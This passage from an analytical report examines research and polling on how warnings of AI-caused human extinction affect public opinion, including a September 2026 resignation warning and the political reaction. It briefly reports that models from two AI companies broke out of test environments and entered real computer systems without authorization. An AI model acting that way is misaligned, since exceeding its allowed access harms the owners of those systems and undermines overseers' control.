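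*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested an explicit extinction message. In March 2020 the researchers gave a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some participants also read that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and some read both statements. A control group read only the definition. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale of support from 0 to 4.

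Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 in the control group and 2.41 after the frightening sentence about extinction. The hopeful and frightening groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations, and neither differed significantly from the control group. Pictures of killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw those pictures with the extinction sentence. The pictures of the *Terminator* skeleton that editors often put above AI stories may therefore matter mainly when the text is also alarming.

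Much the same team questioned 1,205 of these participants again six months later for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022). In the first survey, 13% had described AI in terms of a Pandora's box and 9% in terms of progress. Only 56 people, about 3%, had mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. People who followed technology news were more likely to use either frame. They also became more favorable to AI. Those who followed such news almost daily moved about 0.3 points further up a five-point scale than those who rarely did. Brewer and colleagues attribute this to mostly positive coverage in 2020, but they did not control what anyone read, and people who enjoy technology news may have been warming to AI anyway.

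### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

After the extinction statement of May 2023, some critics complained that such warnings drew attention away from damage AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Some critics add that the focus on future catastrophe suits the technology companies.

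According to one argument, warnings about extinction use up some of the limited attention of people and institutions, so less is left for biased software, deepfakes and lost jobs, and less gets done about them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the premises and finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not decreased and has sometimes grown alongside the debate about extinction. That doesn't quite settle the matter, since attention to these harms might have grown faster without that debate.

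*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on individual readers. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only their content would differ. One group read five items about existential threats, another five about present harms, and a third five about benefits. The control group read none.

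Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The ratings requested differed somewhat between experiments. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If those headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how ratings of immediate harms changed compared with the control group.

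| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
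| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of tests, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Six of the seven changes were increases, including the only significant one. The fall in perceived impact in the second experiment just missed the threshold. A repeat of that fall would have given the distraction argument some support, but the third and largest experiment showed a small rise that was not significant.

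Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even after reading about extinction. Oddly, they expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact. Perhaps they gave any serious harm a high score, which left little room to rate extinction higher.

These experiments measured concern. Attention is harder than concern to share between issues, as Sisco and colleagues found for climate change during the pandemic. An editor who gives the front page to human extinction can't also give it to biased hiring software, and lawmakers have limited days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators'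 attention.

The survey experiments don't show whether extinction warnings distracted institutions such as legislatures from other AI harms. Testing that would require counting articles, hearings and grants before and after a burst of such warnings. For newspapers, Allaham and colleagues' count for 2022 to 2024 is somewhat reassuring, because societal harms such as lost jobs appeared in seven times as many articles as existential risk.

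### Which messages make people want to act

Campaigners have a different reason to avoid talking about extinction, since it may not move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns should start with jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public on AI risk, and their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail, but they do have an interest in showing that the kind of campaign they recommend can work.

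In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw four messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which would make people likeliest to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. After 15 rounds, a participant had seen each message about three times:

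15 × 4 / 18 = 3.3

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly, with existential risk last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result. Existential risk was worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

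This method produces a ranking, so some theme has to come last even if every message would have persuaded people. Without a control group, the researchers couldn't tell whether any message would have increased action. Participants were also predicting their own behavior, which people often do badly. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain, so the top-ranked theme may be a weaker call to action than its score suggests. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also pull down the average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

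Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people don't respond to warnings of extinction:

- Reminders of death make people defensive, according to what psychologists call terror management theory.
- People underestimate how fast something grows if it keeps doubling, so a scenario like "AI 2027" feels unrealistic to them.
- People engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and remember it better. Psychologists call this the self-reference effect.

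The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations accounts for reactions to AI, and its own results don't fit the first one well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than the extinction messages. In focus groups, people repeatedly brought up the suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, and online searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after the news about Raine, so people evidently don't avoid every story about AI and death.

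The difficulty people have with exponential growth could explain why they doubt that AI will improve very quickly, but a warning about extinction doesn't have to depend on speed. The self-reference effect fits better, since most people have a job or know a child. But people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs, even though many of them have retired. They may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren. A simpler possible explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is that people find extinction unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated extinction less likely than immediate harms.

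A message can mobilize people without informing them. Participants in the Seismic test answered no factual questions about AI, so the ranking doesn't show which messages they understood. Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend vivid cases such as Raine's, partly because of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They note that this can make such deaths seem more common than they are, but still consider the stories useful for raising AI's salience. That may be good campaigning, but a journalist who did the same would mislead readers about the size of the problem.

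The campaign strategy also depends on laws having effects beyond their original purpose. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over chatbot suicides will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Even if the strategy worked, many supporters of those laws might never learn how AI could cause a catastrophe.

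### Longer texts and a public debate

One sentence or five headlines may not be enough to change many people's minds. Participants in two 2026 studies spent much longer on the subject.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the event.

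The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer at all. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so a few answers could move the median by a whole range. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their answers more.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
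|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row amounts to two people, so it can't show that experts found the case unconvincing. Newcomers may have changed their views most because the arguments were new to them. They may also have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. There was no control group, but probably little else would have changed attendees' minds in an hour.

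This audience was also unusual. Its average estimate before the talk was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The 2023 question did not ask respondents to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded, which may explain part of the gap. Attendees, especially the newcomers, also became more confident in their estimates. But Kestin and Soares asked no factual questions, so they can't tell whether the newcomers had learned more about AI or only become surer of their opinions.

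The other study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested a common complaint from critics that reporters mislead readers by writing as if AI systems think and make decisions. In the experiment, 815 Americans read excerpts from articles about AI. Most were given seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, with either this humanlike language or more technical wording. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on who should take responsibility for harm and whether people might lose control of AI. The evidence favored little or no effect of the wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

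A separate group of 97 people read excerpts about catastrophic risks and major harms to society, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. They included it to check that reading could change opinions at all. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

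After reading, this group thought AI's effect on society was less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). Participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so some of the change in confidence may come from the questions. The result on losing control of AI, a central part of many catastrophe arguments, was inconclusive.

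The fall in confidence deserves a follow-up study, because Witte's theory predicts that people who see a threat but no remedy will avoid the subject. Hou and colleagues did not check whether these readers wanted to read more about AI or less.

### Messengers and remedies

There is little evidence on how the messenger affects people's response to warnings about AI catastrophe. *AI x-risk in the news* describes tests by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks. The group measured people's concern on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after they saw real news items about existential risk from AI. Items from reputable outlets seemed to raise concern more, and an item from *The Economist* raised it by more than 2.5 points. But the items also differed in content, so the tests can't separate the effect of trust in the outlet from the effect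 of the content. A better experiment would attribute the same warning to different people, such as a university scientist, the head of an AI company, and a senator from each party. Benegal and Scruggs varied the speaker's party in this way for climate change.

None of these experiments compared an extinction warning alone with the same warning plus efficacy information, such as an explanation of how governments could limit dangerous AI training. The closest 2026 research is about AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published in February, reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI. It also examines the role of people's belief in what scientists can achieve together. These experiments can't show whether information about remedies would make a frightening message more useful. An accurate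 consensus message about extinction would also be hard to write, because experts disagree about how likely extinction is.

### What people still know weeks later

The most direct test of understanding was a pilot for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which tested definitions of AI rather than messages about extinction. In the pilot, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, including one on whether its results are always accurate. They then read one of five short definitions, all describing AI as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data, and rated the statements again. Their scores improved, and 21% said their understanding had changed.

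But everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. The scoring also counted the belief that AI could develop consciousness as a misconception, although philosophers and scientists disagree about whether it could. The FrameWorks Institute later tested messages about bias in AI on 7,867 people, but none concerned extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory has measured public awareness since December 2022 by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The group reported in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that 24% of 300 Americans surveyed named AI or something similar, such as robots. In a later survey, 34% did. The question has the advantage of not mentioning AI, but someone who knew about the danger only from the *Terminator* films could give the same answer as someone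 who had read Bostrom.

Hoes and Gilardi repeated their test of distraction, but they ran all three experiments themselves within five months. The Seismic ranking, the Harvard survey and the "Doomsday" result each come from a single test. All the experiments measured people's answers soon after they read or heard something. Brewer and colleagues waited six months, but they measured attitudes without giving anyone news to read.

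None of these researchers checked weeks later whether people could explain how an AI system might escape human control or what might prevent it. What people learn from a single article about AI may fade within weeks, as it did for readers of climate reporting in Nyhan and colleagues' study.

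## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the reaction

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, posted a message about AI catastrophe on X that had more than 100 million views within days. Studies testing similar messages have usually had a few hundred or a few thousand participants. Pollsters repeatedly questioned Americans about AI over the next three weeks. Because nobody controlled who saw the post, the polls can't isolate its effect, but they show who was worried that month and which groups had become more worried since 2023.

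### From the summer break-ins to the evening news

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without authorization. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains Anthropic's own cases. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real, and it found no attempt by them to hide what they did.

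Coxon had spent three years doing research at the two companies. In his posts he accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, backed him publicly and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. On September 9 Geoffrey Hinton said on the BBC program *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

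Hubinger was giving a personal estimate and considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. His 10% therefore mostly concerned systems that companies had not yet built. Someone who heard only the percentage could easily have thought he meant existing chatbots.

Politicians responded within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. On September 14, six days after Coxon's post, AI was the top story on the evening newscasts of ABC, NBC and CBS.

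President Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax". He also opposed slowing AI development because he thought China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). On September 29 he met AI executives at the White House and held a press briefing with them.

### Why this warning spread

People more senior than Coxon had already made much the same argument. The *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier resignations. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about one million views in 48 hours.

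Huamani reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but Lichtenberg counts views, and one person can view a post several times. The view counts may also cover different periods, since Sharma's covers two days and Lichtenberg gives no period for Leike's. Still, Coxon's post got at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and about 100 times as many as Sharma's, a gap too large for these differences to explain.

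Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Coxon's audience was already angry about data centers. Several organizations tracking public opinion found that it turned against data centers in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. More than 70% opposed having one near them. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who are from opposite parties, had welcomed the industry and then moved to restrict it.

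People had also been growing more negative about AI in general. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had worsened after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey from late June, also shows rising worry about lost jobs.

Opposition to data centers does not easily explain the September reaction. Most Americans already opposed local data centers by July, when more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. That letter did not cause a comparable political reaction. People can also worry about their electricity bills without believing that AI will kill everyone. Data centers may have made people more willing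 to think badly of AI companies without making them more likely to believe a particular accusation.

Another explanation is that people still working at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Besides Hubinger, the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton supported his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". An endorsement from the head of a research team makes it much harder for a company to present a resignation as one person's grievance. But if the post reached most of its audience overnight, these endorsements probably contributed more to the later news coverage than to the initial views.

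The summer's break-ins also gave reporters a recent event to cite, which Leike and Sharma had not been able to offer. In September 2026 a reporter could put "AI may escape human control", a forecast in May 2024, next to companies' own statements that their models had entered other organizations' computers. A misconfigured test is weak evidence that AI will cause human extinction, but it makes a warning easier to picture and to put in a headline.

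Lichtenberg's last explanation doesn't depend on the quality of the warning. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a chain reaction an "availability cascade" when people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. The name comes from the availability heuristic, since each repetition makes the claim come to mind more easily. In a related process, the information cascade, people copy others because the crowd seems to know more than they do.

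A simple example shows how little information a cascade can contain. Suppose that readers decide one after another whether to share a warning, and that each has a private hunch about whether it is sound. Each hunch is right 60% of the time. If the first two readers share the warning, the third sees two votes in favor, which outweigh one private doubt. The third reader therefore shares it regardless, and so does everyone afterward. The same happens in reverse if the first two ignore it. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again. The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is:

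(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.31

If a million readers each voted on their own hunch, the majority would almost never be wrong. In the cascade, a million people may share the warning on the basis of only two hunches.

A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claims. Cascades can also explain why nearly identical posts had different results, since a few early shares by popular accounts may be enough to start a cascade. But almost anything that spreads quickly looks like a cascade afterward. To test the explanation, a researcher would need X's records of who shared the post first and a way to tell whether later readers had judged the argument themselves or shared the post because others had.

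The break-ins and the endorsements best explain why editors and senators took the warning seriously. Chance and copying could account for much of the difference in view counts. Anger over data centers probably helped the post spread, although Lichtenberg has no evidence that the people who opposed them were the ones who shared it.

### The counter-frames

Several critics accepted that Coxon was sincere but thought his warning served the companies he was criticizing. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes this case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (*Fortune*, 2026). He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors paying very high prices need to believe the technology is very powerful, he argues, and warning that it could end civilization makes it sound that way. Coxon had written that his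 warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, whether or not anybody intended it.

Serazio is right that a real danger and a commercial motive can coexist. His argument is more persuasive about executives who warn of catastrophe while raising money than about an employee who quits and tells the public not to trust his employers. It is also hard to test, because if a warning counts as marketing even when its author means the opposite, then every warning from inside the industry counts as marketing. Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. The sale shows that talk of extinction did not scare investors away, but it is not evidence that such talk attracted them.

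The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*, that the industry has imposed the whole story on the public. He calls Coxon a junior researcher and complains that journalists hardly examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from because they assumed that people who build the technology must know best. Ball thinks the companies have promoted for years a myth of brilliant men making machines that nobody else can understand. He therefore wants critics to dispute the framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

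Ball's complaint about sources is a good one. Expertise in training AI models doesn't make an engineer an authority on how governments would respond to a dangerous system, or on how to estimate the probability of human extinction. Reporters could have asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10%. But Ball's claim that the industry imposed the idea doesn't fit his own history of it, which mentions Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. None of them made their warnings as employees of an AI company.

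Conservative critics blamed the press. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Jorge Bonilla (2026) accused ABC and NBC of "echoing hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse". He writes for NewsBusters, a site run by the Media Research Center, which campaigns against what it sees as falsehoods in the news media. He thought the broadcasts supported "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. For instance, large AI companies might welcome strict rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

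Bonilla and Serazio write for very different audiences, but both think the big companies gain from the fear, Serazio through investors and Bonilla through rules that keep out competitors. Both mechanisms are possible. But a company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it against the evidence about AI systems, which neither writer does in making this argument.

Bonilla praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. Giving both sides equal weight misled readers about the cause of global warming. The practice is easier to defend in coverage of extinction from AI, because researchers differ widely on it, as long as viewers learn what the disagreement is about. In *The Intercept*, Natasha Lennard revived the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing.

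Arguments from the climate dispute also returned when Watts Up With That, a blog that has long rejected mainstream climate science, applied skeptical reasoning to AI. Climate skeptics have often argued that alarmed experts exaggerate and that nobody can forecast a complicated system decades ahead. The second argument is stronger against AI warnings than it was against climate science, because climate forecasts rest on measurements and well-tested physics, while Hubinger's 10% is one person's judgment about machines that don't exist yet. But this uncertainty is no reason to assume the danger is small.

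Trump, who replied "hoax", is the person most able to influence Republican voters. His other argument, about China, may be more effective because someone can believe all of Coxon's warning and still oppose slowing down if they think China would build the same systems anyway. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to make staying ahead a priority.

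### A warning with nothing to do

Another complaint was that people heard the warning and carried on as before. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay from October, describes an imaginary person who reads Hubinger's estimate while washing up and opens a chatbot within the hour to draft an email. It cites a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 Americans, conducted a year earlier by the polling company YouGov. In the survey, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

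But continuing to use a chatbot is a poor test of whether people mean what they tell pollsters, because one person quitting ChatGPT makes no measurable difference to the risk of extinction. As with climate change, the useful responses are mostly collective, such as voting, writing to representatives or supporting a law. A better test would be whether people did more of those things after September 8.

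News reports did not always mention such responses. Huamani's article describes the danger of AI escaping human control, blames competition between companies, and quotes Coxon's moral charge that the companies are gambling with people's lives. The only remedies it mentions are the companies' own monitoring and guardrails, so three of Entman's four elements are well developed but the fourth, the remedy, is not. Readers of longer articles could learn about Sanders's plan for a pause or the treaty proposed in Britain, but those who saw only the posts or a short report would have had little idea that anyone was proposing a solution.

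Under Witte's theory of fear appeals, this combination is the most likely to make people avoid a subject. Extinction messages had also come last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking of messages that might move Americans to act. But nobody measured avoidance that autumn, and people told pollsters what they wanted the government to do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found 86% in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

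Many Americans doubted that politicians would deliver this. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28 by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. People who want a law but trust neither party to write it may feel nearly as helpless as people who have never heard of a remedy.

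### What the polls asked

Several polls that month produced headlines about a majority fearing human extinction. Their questions and results differed. In the table, the result from the magazine The Argument comes from a survey of voters, and the others from surveys of Americans in general.

| Poll | When | What people answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, cited by SmarterArticles | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
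| The Argument | May 29 to June 3, 2026 | Whether extinction from AI is likely | About a quarter thought so |
| Politico, cited by Goddard | Published September 16, 2026 | Whether there is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63% thought so |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

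Wording and sampling probably explain most of the differences in the last column, so they don't show that fear nearly tripled between June and September. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% could sincerely call it a real possibility, say they are somewhat concerned, and also say it isn't likely. The Quinnipiac wording, with both "could" and "potentially", is the easiest of the four to agree with. The drop from the first row to the second would also be odd if it reflected a real change in opinion, because other pollsters found people becoming more negative about AI over that period.

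Questions that pollsters repeated allow more useful comparisons. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) results published in March. The break-ins, the July letter and Coxon's post all came between the two polls. Even if these events made Americans more afraid of extinction, their views of AI in everyday life barely changed.

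People may treat the two questions separately because they can check one of them against their own experience. They use AI at work or see its effects on their children, so they learn little about that question from a stranger's post about the end of the decade. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents, the main subject of the warnings.

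CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, found similarly mixed views. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet most wanted to slow development rather than stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs. These answers give little support to the idea that people were panicking or that they had stopped taking the subject seriously.

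### How the gap between liberals and conservatives opened

The longest record of American worry about extinction comes from a YouGov question asking how concerned people were, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". On April 3, 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November, 43% of 1,989 adults said so (YouGov, 2023).

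Concern did not rise steadily in the two years after the wave of warnings in spring 2023, despite all the coverage AI received in that time. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 with a similar question, in which 36% were concerned. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, the figure was 49%. In June 2025, YouGov found that 43% were concerned.

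By September 2026, people were divided along political lines in a way the overall figure didn't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the two ends of the political spectrum.

| Group | Concerned in 2023 | Concerned in September 2026 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |
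| Liberals minus conservatives | −3 | +17 | +20 |

The last row shows that the gap moved by 20 points, from conservatives being slightly more worried to liberals being much more worried. Liberals account for 19 of those points:

(61 − 42) − (44 − 45) = 19 + 1 = 20

The gap opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives' views stayed about the same. The one-point fall among conservatives is smaller than the usual sampling error for a group of this size and may not reflect a real change. In the earlier split over climate change, the views of both parties had shifted.

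Trump's "hoax" remark can't easily explain this pattern. YouGov had published the figures by September 15, and it is unclear whether its respondents had heard the remark. If the remark had persuaded conservatives to dismiss the danger, their concern should have fallen, but it didn't. At most, Trump could have kept their concern from rising by then.

Part of the gap also predated Coxon's post. Early in 2026 YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology", not AI in particular, would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. This nine-point difference isn't directly comparable with the later 17-point gap, because party isn't the same as ideology and some respondents must have been thinking of nuclear weapons. But it suggests that liberals had started to become more concerned before September.

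One possible reason is that liberals came to associate AI with a president they opposed. Merkley and Stecula found that Republicans grew skeptical of climate change partly in response to messages from Democrats, and liberals may have reacted to the president in the same way. Conservatives, meanwhile, heard Cruz call the risk scary and Trump call it a hoax. Another possible reason is that liberals worry more about AI's effect on the environment, and this worry has spread to AI in general. YouGov's figures don't show which explanation is right, because neither survey recorded where respondents got their opinions.

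Later polls from September found the same partisan divide, though its size depended on the question. In an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". In the AP-NORC poll a week later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

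Republicans therefore had not rejected the whole subject the way many of them had rejected climate change. They were less alarmed than Democrats and more worried about losing to China, but most still wanted slower development and human control. That could change if party leaders settle on opposite positions, because AI is a newer issue and many people probably have no firm opinion on it yet. In Britain, where voters had no reason to take cues from Trump or Cruz, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also found growing concern after the September warnings.

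### After September

The story lasted well beyond the first week. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". On October 8 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged employees who cared about safety to leave the leading companies. Ball, Serazio and SmarterArticles were still arguing about Coxon's post that month, more than four weeks after it appeared.

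The subject stayed in the news later in the autumn, but in a different form. Leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown in September. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further and proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Such a story keeps the danger in view and gives reporters a remedy to examine, which Coxon's warning alone did not. But it is also about negotiations between companies, which readers may find easier to ignore than a colleague's warning that everyone could die.

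It is harder to establish whether the public was still thinking about extinction by December. The polls about human survival came out within about three weeks of Coxon's post. YouGov asked Americans about AI again on November 5, in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), but that question covers all of AI's effects and can't show whether fear of extinction had lasted.

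The polls also measured how worried people were, not how high AI ranked among their concerns. In The Argument's survey before the summer incidents, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Eight in ten adults later told AP-NORC that human control of AI was very important, but they were rating one goal at a time, and a person can rate many goals as very important without basing their vote on any of them. Data centers became prominent in several races before the November midterm elections. Voters who cared about them could act on a specific local proposal, while those worried about extinction had no clear party to support.

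A rise in salience would be better evidence that the warnings had a lasting effect than another poll in which a large majority say they are concerned. The 2023 warnings came from people at least as eminent as Coxon and Hubinger, and two years later YouGov found Americans slightly less worried about extinction than they had been in April 2023.

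## The four coverage histories side by side

Critics and supporters of warnings about AI cite the same precedents but judge them differently. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that a "fear-based narrative" destroyed civilian nuclear power in the United States, that opposition to genetic engineering held back useful crops, and that the same could happen to AI. *Go Mobilize*, a research project by someone who has joined AI protests, treats the European campaign against GM crops as a success that AI protesters could learn from.

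The comparison is a better guide the more closely the cases resemble each other. In the table, the GM column describes Britain, where the backlash happened, and the party cues for climate change and AI are American.

| | Climate change | GM food | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | Scientists, then politicians and campaigners | Campaigners, one dissenting scientist, newspapers | Technologists, later toxicologists | AI researchers and heads of AI companies |
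| Who denied it | Industry-backed groups, then Republican leaders | Ministers, companies, many scientists | Chemists who thought grey goo impossible | President Trump, and critics who see a sales pitch |
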